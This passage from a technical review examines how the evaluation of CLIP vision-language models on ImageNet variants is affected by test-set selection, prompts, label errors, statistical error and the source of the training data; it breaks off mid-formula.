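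Later work also disputes that the backgrounds cause the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that masking out the background hardly changed the gap between the groups for two CLIP models, which stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. These objections don't affect the selection argument, which requires only that CLIP's failures determined which photographs went into the hard group, whatever caused those failures.

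A cleaner experiment would change only the filter model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 filter models on four language datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on each filter model's internal vectors, removed the test examples those classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

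Stronger filter models generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change is probably noise, because many scores were close together near chance. But models built on the same pre-trained network as the filter lost the most, as expected from the selection argument.

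Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favours examples on which human annotators disagree, so doubtful labels can determine the ranking. ImageNet-A should have less of this problem, since its makers reviewed every image by hand. But its filter was more extreme because it kept only the hardest images, while filters for language data typically remove only the easiest.

### Class lists and label mapping

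The number of candidate classes affects accuracy. If a model picks the correct class out of 1,000, it will also pick it from any shorter list of those classes that includes it, because the correct class already scored higher than all the others. Shortening the list can therefore raise a model's accuracy on the same images but never lower it.

How much a model gains from a shorter class list depends on which mistakes it makes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose 200 classes for which any confusion would be a serious error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided near-identical pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Two models that tie on 1,000 classes can therefore differ on these 200, because a model that mostly confuses dog breeds gains much more from the shorter list than one that confuses cats with candles. Zero-shot models may gain more than others where class names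 overlap. Removing "notebook computer" from the list, for example, would probably correct most of OpenCLIP's errors on laptops.

Taori and colleagues restrict ImageNet to the variant's classes, and on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet they also consider only a model's predictions for those classes. Letting the same model choose from all 1,000 classes on ImageNet-A will lower its score, so the two scores aren't comparable.

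For ObjectNet, researchers must also decide which of its 313 classes correspond to ImageNet classes. The mapping is even less natural for some video datasets. One has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so Taori and colleagues counted an ImageNet classifier's answer as "person" if it was "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver".

Zero-shot CLIP doesn't need this workaround, because the user can use "person" as a class name. In the CLIP paper, using each dataset's own class names instead of ImageNet's raised average effective robustness across seven test sets by five points, but most of the gain came from a few sets whose classes fit ImageNet's poorly. Accuracy on ObjectNet also rose by 2.3 points, even though its shared classes were supposed to match ImageNet's closely.

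That is more than the 1.8 points that CLIP-RD's loss added over CLIP-KD's on ImageNet, and it required no training. If one study uses ObjectNet's class names and another uses ImageNet's, a reader could easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the training regime.

### Prompts

The wording around the class name matters about as much. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 64.2% on ImageNet with the bare class name, 66.9% with "A photo of" before the name, and 68.6% with an average over 80 handwritten templates. Huang and colleagues reported 66.7% for this model, which is close to the single-template figure. Comparing their figure with another model's 80-template score would put CLIP at a disadvantage of nearly two points.

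Prompts can also change the gap between ImageNet and a variant. A template that mentions a photograph describes ImageNet images well but pencil sketches badly, so adding templates about drawings would probably help more on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet. The way people choose templates may also favour ImageNet. Allingham and colleagues point out that prompt writers commonly need labelled validation images to see which wording works. Templates refined on ImageNet and then reused on other datasets will tend to suit ImageNet best.

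Using identical templates for every model isn't entirely neutral, because a template's effect depends on the captions the model learned from. When Allingham and colleagues scored templates by how strongly a CLIP model matched them to test images, templates containing the word "person" ranked near the top for ImageNet, although they had little to do with its classes. One likely reason is that words for people are very common in web captions. They corrected for this by subtracting each template's average match with unrelated images. Their weighted average of templates then beat a plain average on ImageNet and four of its variants. A model trained on captions with a different vocabulary might need different templates, so a fixed set could favour the training regime it was written for.

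Some zero-shot errors come from the class name rather than the image, and better templates only partly fix them. *From What to How* (2025) compares zero-shot classifiers with linear classifiers trained on the same kind of image vectors. The zero-shot classifiers were less affected by spurious correlations but did significantly worse with ambiguous names and with images that contain writing. Longer descriptions helped by varying amounts, and were especially useful for images that contain writing.

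### Label errors

Errors in ImageNet's own labels matter most when two models have close scores. Mistakes confined to one class have little effect, since each class accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the main ImageNet score. Images that show objects from more than one class are a much larger problem. A model that names an object other than the labeled one gives a defensible answer, but the standard score counts it as wrong.

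Suppose that 9,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images contain objects from more than one class. That is 18%, the middle of Kisel and colleagues' estimated range. If one training regime makes a model name the labelled object 3 percentage points more often on those images, the model gains 270 correct answers, or 0.54 points overall. The gain would reflect which object the model tends to name, not how well it recognises objects.

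Labelling errors probably affect some models more than others, because a model trained on ImageNet's labels can learn the annotators' habits, while a zero-shot model sees only the class names. A 0.5-point lead on ImageNet that disappears on a variant may come entirely from these learned habits. If the errors affected all models equally, they would lower every score and slightly shrink the differences. Scoring both models again on a relabelled version of the validation images that accepts several answers would help show whether labelling errors explain the lead.

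The variants also have labelling problems. Taori and colleagues cite a re-examination of ObjectNet that found possible label errors, although most models' accuracy still dropped substantially after allowing for them.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a test score is an estimate based on a limited number of images. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independently chosen images, the standard error of its score is

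√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At 70% on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 7,500) = 0.0053, or about 0.5 percentage points. At 80% on ImageNet's 50,000 images, it is about 0.2 points. For the CLIP ViT-B/16 scores from Huang and colleagues, the formula gives:

| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
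|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 66.7% | 0.21 points | ±0.4 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 46.1% | 0.22 points | ±0.4 points |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 74.0% | 0.25 points | ±0.5 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 60.9% | 0.49 points | ±1.0 points |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 47.9% | 0.58 points | ±1.1 points |

For the 18,574 ObjectNet images in shared classes, the standard error is at most 0.37 points.

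These figures are probably somewhat too small because the images are not fully independent, and repeated images of one object provide less information than the same number of images of different objects. Most of ImageNet's "planetarium" photographs show one building, and ImageNet-Sketch contains flipped and rotated copies of some drawings.

Sampling error can't explain a gap as large as CLIP's 35-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch, but it can easily produce a small reversal. If one regime leads by 0.3 points on ImageNet and trails by 0.3 on ImageNet-V2, the two may be equally good on both.

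### Comparing two models on the same images

The margins in the table are for one model at a time. When two models take the same test, we can compare them more precisely, because both face the same easy and hard images. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

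difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

McNemar's test compares two models on the same images using z = (b − c) / √(b + c), where b is the number of images that only the first model classifies correctly and c is the number that only the second does. If the models were equally accurate, z would lie outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose two models are tested on the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A. The first model alone is right on 450 images, and the second alone is right on 375. The difference is 75 images, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of √825 / 7,500, or 0.38 points. This gives z = 2.6, which is good evidence of a real difference between these two models. If we treated the scores as coming from separate sets of images, the standard error would be about 0.8 points at accuracies near 50%, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

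Pairing helps less when the models make very different mistakes. If one model alone is right on 1,500 images and the other alone on 1,425, instead of 450 and 375, the difference is still 1.0 point, but z falls to 1.4. So a given sample can usually detect a smaller difference between two similar CLIP models than between CLIP and a ResNet-50.

Testing on more variants raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. If two equally good models are compared on five independent tests, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A single small disagreement on one of several variants is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless someone predicted it beforehand.

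A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal, since the test may be too small to detect a difference. Evidence for equality can come from comparing how probable the results are under the hypotheses "no difference" and "some difference". *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) uses this method to compare a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on records of where people look in images. The results were 222 times as probable under "no difference" as under "some difference" on ImageNet, and 89 times as probable on ObjectNet. These ratios depend on the size of difference that the "some difference" hypothesis assumes.

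### Variation between training runs

Standard errors and paired tests describe two particular trained models, but the usual question is about training regimes. Two runs of the same regime can produce somewhat different models, which make different mistakes, because each run starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Testing on more images would measure each model more precisely, but it wouldn't show how another run would have turned out.

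If the true accuracies of models from the same regime have a standard deviation of s between runs, and e is the standard error from the paired comparison, the standard error of the difference between two regimes with one run each is

√(e² + 2s²)

In the example above, e was 0.38 points. If s were 0.5 points, the total would be 0.80 points, and the 1.0-point difference would no longer be convincing evidence that one regime is better.

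The value of s in that example is invented, and there seem to be few published measurements of it for vision-language models on the ImageNet variants. An obvious reason is the amount of computation required. CLIP's largest convolutional model took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, so repeating a run several times is rarely practical. In the CLIP experiments, average accuracy across many datasets rose smoothly with computing power, but accuracy on individual datasets was much more erratic. It was unclear whether this came from chance differences between runs or from accuracy actually falling on some tasks as models grew.

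Repeating a comparison with different architectures partly substitutes for repeating the same run. Chung and colleagues compared CLIP-RD with CLIP-KD on ten teacher-student pairs, and CLIP-RD had higher ImageNet accuracy in all ten. If the new loss made no difference and the pairs were independent, CLIP-RD would score higher in all ten by chance about once in 1,000 times. Small gains across all ten pairs are better evidence about the training regime than one larger gain from a single pair, however many images the test contains.

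## How the source of the training data favours some variants over others

Two CLIP models can have almost the same ImageNet score and still be ten points apart on a variant, because they learned from different collections of images. A clear case is OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Both went through about 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, so neither model size nor the amount of data explains the differences. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list these scores:

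| Test set | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 62.9% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 56.0% | 55.1% | −0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 43.9% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 73.5% | +4.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% | +7.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 21.6% | −9.8 |

The differences on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but the differences on the other three variants are too large for that. LAION's model scores higher on ImageNet-Sketch and OpenAI's scores higher on ImageNet-A, so which model someone chooses would depend on which of these benchmarks they used. The average over the five variants is 48.6% for OpenAI's model and 48.7% for LAION's, so a paper that reported only the average would make the two models look equally robust.

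*TinyCLIP* (2023) gives nearly the same figures for four of the variants but lower ones for ObjectNet, where the two models are still close, at about 30%. The ObjectNet figures are probably lower because of a different choice of candidate classes.

### Resemblance between training and test images

The simplest explanation for such differences is that some training collections resemble a given variant more than others do. If a collection contains many drawings with captions that name the subject, the image encoder has to learn which features of a line drawing go with the word "lighthouse". A collection of photographs provides no such examples. The same argument applies to product pictures, which show one object on a plain background, and to amateur snapshots, which show objects at odd angles in untidy rooms.

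ImageNet's validation images are nearly all photographs, so extra drawings in the training data do little for the main ImageNet score, as long as enough photographs remain. A change of source can therefore change the score on one variant by several points while the ImageNet score stays the same.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between two images' vectors in a CLIP model. By this measure, 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet validation images, the figures are 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate in LAION.

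That correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches on the web. An experiment in the same paper gives stronger causal evidence. The team started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images, selected the 100 million most similar to ImageNet's validation images, and trained a ViT-B/32 on them. They then did the same with the 100 million most similar to ImageNet-Sketch.

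| Images kept | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to ImageNet | 62.8% | 47.5% | 70.4% |
| Most similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 62.3% | 50.2% | 72.7% |

The ranking reverses even though the two models differ only in which half of the same collection they were trained on. The half-point gap on ImageNet could be variation between runs. The gaps of 2.7 points on the drawings and 2.3 points on the renditions are harder to explain that way, and they favour the model whose training data more closely resembles those images.

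### Six sources compared

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of sources. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public datasets and tested them on ImageNet and four variants, but not ImageNet-A.

| Collection | Pairs | Where the images come from | Variants on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | None |
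| LAION | 15 million | Web pages of all kinds | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions (CC12M) | 12 million | Unspecified web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | A stock-image site | ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | None |

Nguyen and colleagues trained weaker and stronger models on each source by varying the number of training pairs and the length of training. They needed several models per source because the models also differ in ImageNet accuracy. Each source's models formed their own linear trend. On ImageNet-V2 the six lines nearly coincided, so a model's ImageNet score predicted its ImageNet-V2 score regardless of source. On the other variants the lines separated and had different slopes, and no source did best on every variant.

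When two data sources have separate lines, models with equal ImageNet scores score differently on the variant. If the model from the source with the higher line is slightly worse on ImageNet, it still scores higher on the variant, so the ranking reverses. Adding data from the same source doesn't move a model onto another source's line.

The best-performing sources mostly fit the idea that training images help more when they resemble the test images. Reddit users photograph their own belongings, much as ObjectNet's workers did, and stock-image sites sell illustrations as well as photographs. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They showed that the source matters, but not which of its images are responsible, and differences in captions between sources could also contribute. The carefully curated Wikipedia set did not generally beat collections with minimal filtering.

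The models were also small by current standards, and most were trained on at most 15 million image-text pairs. Nguyen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for larger models, because using more or less data from one source usually doesn't change the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on a variant.

### Why a mixture falls between its parts

Mixing two sources of training data may not combine their advantages, such as RedCaps's on ObjectNet and Shutterstock's on sketches. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mixtures of YFCC and LAION. At the same ImageNet accuracy, these models were less robust on each variant than models trained only on the better source for that variant. With 7.5 million pairs from each source, the models' trend line lay between the lines for YFCC alone and LAION alone, and using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. When they changed the proportions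 in steps, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

They explain this with a mathematical model of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Every dataset has a direction θ along which its two classes differ, and a signal-to-noise ratio ρ, which is high when the classes are easy to separate. A linear classifier trained on the data recovers θ with some random error. For a large number of dimensions, its accuracy on test set j is

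Φ(cos(θⱼ, θ) · ρⱼ · s)

Here θ is the direction of the training data, and θⱼ and ρⱼ belong to the test set. The number s collects everything else about training, including the amount of data and the algorithm. Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Writing this for two test sets and dividing one by the other removes s:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy 2) = [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)] · Φ⁻¹(accuracy 1)

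This is a straight line on the probit scale. More data or a better algorithm changes s and moves the model along the line. Training on data from a different source changes θ, which changes the slope. Miller and colleagues' formula treated the classifier as fixed and the shift as a random direction, so it could not represent a training source that happens to resemble the variant.

An invented example shows how two sources can tie on ImageNet but differ on a set of drawings. Let ImageNet's direction be 0° and the drawings' direction be 60°, with both test sets equally hard. One source points to −20° and the other to +20°. Both are 20° from ImageNet, so they give the same ImageNet accuracy, say 84% (a probit value of 1). The source at +20° is 40° from the drawings, so its slope is cos 40° / cos 20° = 0.82. The source at −20° is 80° from them, so its slope is 0.18. Multiplying the probit value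 of 1 by these slopes gives accuracies on the drawings of 79% for the source at +20° and 57% for the source at −20°.

Mixing the two sources equally averages their directions, which gives 0° and a slope of 0.5. With the same total amount of data, ImageNet accuracy stays at 84%, and accuracy on the drawings is 69%, between the accuracies from each source alone. In this model, a mixture always has a slope between those of its sources.

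For a linear classifier, combining two training sets is equivalent to combining the outputs of two separately trained models. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result in real networks, which are not linear classifiers. When they averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combination fell on the line of models trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. The method also predicted the line for a three-source mixture before anyone trained a model on it. A team can therefore estimate how a new source would affect results on each variant without retraining on the combined data.

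The same mathematics may explain why filtering helps. LAION's makers scored each candidate pair with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and discarded those with a similarity below 0.3. In the simplified setting, filtering with a more robust model moves the slope of the filtered data towards that model's slope. Nguyen and colleagues call this theoretical evidence, not a full justification. The "source" of the data therefore includes the filter as well as the website. DataComp, a later benchmark for dataset design, compares these choices directly.

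### Whether the captions or the images are responsible

CLIP's training data has captions and different images from ImageNet's, and either difference could explain CLIP's high scores on the variants. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated the two in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) by pairing ImageNet's own images with captions. They recovered the original Flickr title, description and tags for 463,622 of the images, and this text contained the class name in 94% of cases.

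They then trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on these images with their captions, and trained the same image encoder on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most variants the two kinds of model followed the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but did not lift the models above the line. So captions alone did not produce CLIP's robustness when the images came from ImageNet.

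In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the diverse images but removed most of the language. They started with a network trained on the 15 million YFCC images without text, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million of the images, and fine-tuned the network on those labels as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the variants. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

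Fang and colleagues also tested two other explanations for effective robustness. Changing the prompts in over a hundred ways increased it only when accuracy fell, and the increase was about what mixing in random guesses would produce. Contrastive methods that use no text gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. They conclude that effective robustness comes almost entirely from the training distribution. Captions help indirectly, because they let a team use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

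The evidence that training data explain robustness "almost entirely" is weaker than the evidence that they matter. The best CLIP model trained on the original captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so conclusions about strong models depend on extrapolating a linear trend. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, found that this extrapolation can fail when the loss function changes. They compared CLIP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, using class names found in the captions as the cross-entropy labels. The contrastive models were always more robust when trained on YFCC, but the cross-entropy models were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION and CC12M. The better loss therefore depended on the data source, which a purely data-based account doesn't predict.

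A classifier trained on labels extracted from captions learns from fewer and noisier examples than CLIP does, which complicates comparisons between their losses. To compare cross-entropy and contrastive losses at high accuracy, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, built JANuS, a collection of images from four sources for 100 ImageNet classes, in which every image has both a label and a caption. ResNet-50s trained with the two losses performed similarly on small amounts of data. With more data, cross-entropy performed better, and the contrastive loss was never more robust. A cross-entropy model trained on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and as robust on the 100 classes as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

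That comparison favours the smaller dataset, since its images were chosen for the 100 classes in the test and CLIP's were not. It still shows that contrastive training on captions isn't necessary for robustness. The JANuS results also contain an effect of the source with the loss held constant:

| Training images (cross-entropy, ResNet-50) | ImageNet, 100 classes | Average of four variants |
|---|---|---|
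| ImageNet only | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet and OpenImages | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet and LAION | 90.1% | 57.0% |

Replacing OpenImages, a collection of labelled Flickr photographs, with LAION as the second data source left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged but raised the average across four variants (ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -R and -A) by 5.9 points. The LAION mixture was about twice as large, but more data of the same kind should have raised ImageNet accuracy too. The average doesn't show which variants gained.

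These experiments suggest that the images are the main cause and that the objective has a smaller effect, which varies with the source. They don't show which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues name diversity, but a diverse collection also contains more pictures that look like the test images.

### Removing the closest matches

If resemblance is the reason, removing the images that most resemble a variant should lower the score on it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2023 with a rule that makes LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet is:

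1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

The experiment started with the 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images, each with a caption of the form "a photo of a [class name]". All the models used a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

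| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned baseline | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

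Deleting 4% of the images lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch but by only 0.3 on ImageNet. Pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. Each pruning also lowered accuracy on the other variant, as expected, since the two test sets share many drawings. Pruning for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet removed fewer than 300,000 images in each case and hardly changed accuracy. The results were similar without the added ImageNet images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 48.6% to 43.2%.

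Close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The baseline scored about 36 points higher, and pruning removed about 5 of those points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that most of the performance must come from something other than high similarity to the test images.

Their rule removes a drawing of a dog if it is very close to a test drawing of a dog, but keeps drawings of other things and drawings of dogs in a somewhat different pose or style. The team noticed this gap. A model might learn from the remaining drawings how drawings generally represent objects, and combine that with what it has learned about dogs from photographs.

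### Training on photographs alone

A year later, several of the same researchers tested that possibility by sorting LAION images according to style instead of similarity to particular test images (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 of the images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine surface texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, with thresholds set so that about 98% of the images classed as natural or as renditions were classed correctly.

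By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of LAION's images are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset from 2023, or more than 11 million images. The earlier experiment had removed the nearest drawings but kept most of the others.

The sorting produced 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The team trained ViT-B/32 models on the photographs alone, on sets of the same size in which renditions replaced some photographs, and on a random sample of LAION. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R.

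| Training set (57 million pairs) | Photographic test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The photographic column averages ImageNet, three of its variants (ImageNet-V2, -A and ObjectNet) and one other dataset. The rendition column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five datasets from DomainNet, a benchmark that covers several picture styles. Replacing 13 million photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because the architecture, the objective and the number of pairs stayed the same.

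The result also held for smaller training sets. With 4 million to 57 million pairs, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition sets as one trained on ordinary LAION data. The team expects the same for larger collections but did not have enough cleanly sorted images to test this.

The 2023 and 2024 measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. CLIP needs to train on drawings, but they don't have to be near copies of the test drawings. It can probably carry over what it learns about the style from one subject to another, which would explain why pruning the nearest matches had so little effect. Photographs also improve accuracy on renditions, though much less efficiently than renditions do. Models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on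 the rendition sets.

On the photographic variants ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, by contrast, models trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, and both had more than the ImageNet-trained models. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage on those variants. Some property of the web's photographs, such as their range of viewpoints and settings, may explain it, but no experiment of this kind has isolated such a property. Part of the apparent advantage may also come from using ImageNet as the reference test set, and some researchers now hold several reference scores constant instead.

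### OpenAI's and LAION's larger models

LAION's lead on drawings fits these results well, although OpenAI's training set is not public, so nobody outside the company can count the drawings in it. OpenAI's lead on ImageNet-A is harder to explain, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs and LAION also contains many photographs. There are two possible explanations, both of them guesses. LAION's filter discards pairs that an OpenAI model matched poorly, and these may include many of the unusual photographs that would help with ImageNet-A. OpenAI's search for 500,000 different queries may also have covered rare animals and objects more evenly.

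The gap in favour of OpenAI's data seems to widen with model size. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives ImageNet scores and averages over the five variants, and *LAION-5B* (2022) gives scores on ImageNet-V2:

| Model and training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68% | 61.9% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 67% | 59.6% | 56% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75% | 69.8% | 72% |
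| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 73% | 65.4% | 64% |

For ViT-L/14, the gap is about two points on ImageNet, 4.4 points on ImageNet-V2 and eight points on the average. The average can't show whether LAION still leads on ImageNet-Sketch at this size, because a large deficit on ImageNet-A, where scores spread out quickly among strong models, could outweigh such a lead. Training on LAION-2B, about five times larger, raised the ViT-L/14 average only to 66%, which did not close the gap.

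Which training data work better depends on the task. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that models trained on OpenAI's data improve faster with scale on zero-shot classification, while models trained on LAION improve faster on retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. *LAION-5B* reports that the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scored higher than OpenAI's on all six measures of one standard retrieval test.

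Models trained on the two sources also have different strengths within ImageNet. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used labels recording how each validation image differs from a typical picture of its class. They fitted trends across 84 zero-shot CLIP models and many others. At a given overall accuracy, LAION-trained models did better on images with an unusual shape, and models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trends. The two ViT-B/32 models tied on ObjectNet, where doing better on backgrounds and poses should help the OpenAI model, so a strength on one property doesn't translate directly into a variant score.

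### A study that found little difference on ImageNet-R

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict much of this. It compares four ViT-L/14 CLIP models trained on different web collections, none of them OpenAI's. Their results on ImageNet-R ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%, and the paper suggests that how models handle artistic styles depends little on the characteristics of their training data.

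These percentages are not accuracies. They are the relative fall from ImageNet to ImageNet-R, with both tests limited to the same 200 classes:

(ImageNet accuracy − ImageNet-R accuracy) / ImageNet accuracy

If two models both scored 95% on the 200 ImageNet classes, relative falls of 6.3% and 9.5% would mean about 89% and 86% on ImageNet-R. This gap is 0.28 on the logit scale, larger than the 0.21 between the OpenAI and LAION ViT-B/32 models on the same variant, though it looks small because both scores are high. The relative fall also does not show any difference that affects ImageNet and ImageNet-R in the same proportion.

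The choice of models matters more than the choice of measure. All four models were trained on very large web collections, which probably all contain millions of renditions, so the comparison varies the source of the data without varying much of what ImageNet-R tests. In the same study, a smaller network trained only on ImageNet had a relative fall of 35.2%. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that large training sets may already include artistic renditions. Their result is what one would expect from four collections that resemble ImageNet-R about equally.

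## Whether ImageNet is a fair reference for models trained on other data

CLIP models trained on photographs alone still had more effective robustness on the photographic variants than ImageNet-trained models. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on a variant and the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. Part of that difference may come from using ImageNet as the reference test set, since CLIP never trained on ImageNet.

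### The argument against a single reference

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers compare models with the same reference score to separate robustness from general accuracy.
2. The comparison is fair only if the reference score measures how well each model does on images like those it trained on.
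3. ImageNet's validation set meets this condition for ImageNet-trained models, but not for a zero-shot CLIP model, which learned from other images.
4. A model tends to score lower on images unlike its training images, so CLIP's ImageNet score understates its general accuracy.
5. A low ImageNet score leads to a low prediction for the variant. CLIP can then beat the prediction without coping unusually well with the shift.

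An invented example shows how much the choice of reference can matter:

| Model | ImageNet | Web test set | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 48% |
| Trained on web images | 50% | 70% | 48% |

The two models score the same on the variant, so whichever scores lower on the reference test set looks robust. That is the web-trained model if the reference is ImageNet, where it is 20 points behind, and the ImageNet-trained model if the reference is the web test set.

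### A contradiction on ImageNet-V2

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection, and used ImageNet-V2 as the variant. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models' trend line was above the ImageNet models' line, except at very low accuracies. With a YFCC test set as the reference, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. Changing the reference reversed the conclusion about robustness, even though the ImageNet-V2 scores were the same in both comparisons.

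YFCC has no class labels, so the team made its own test set. They searched each image's tags for ImageNet class names and kept the image only if exactly one class matched. For every class with at least 100 such images, they kept 50 out of training for the test set. This gave 22,550 images in 451 classes. For LAION, they searched the whole caption instead, which gave 20,400 images in 408 classes. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so both test sets probably contain more labeling errors than ImageNet.

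### Two references and a plane

Shi and colleagues' solution is to hold both reference scores constant. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the other reference test set, the predicted variant accuracy β(x, y) is given by

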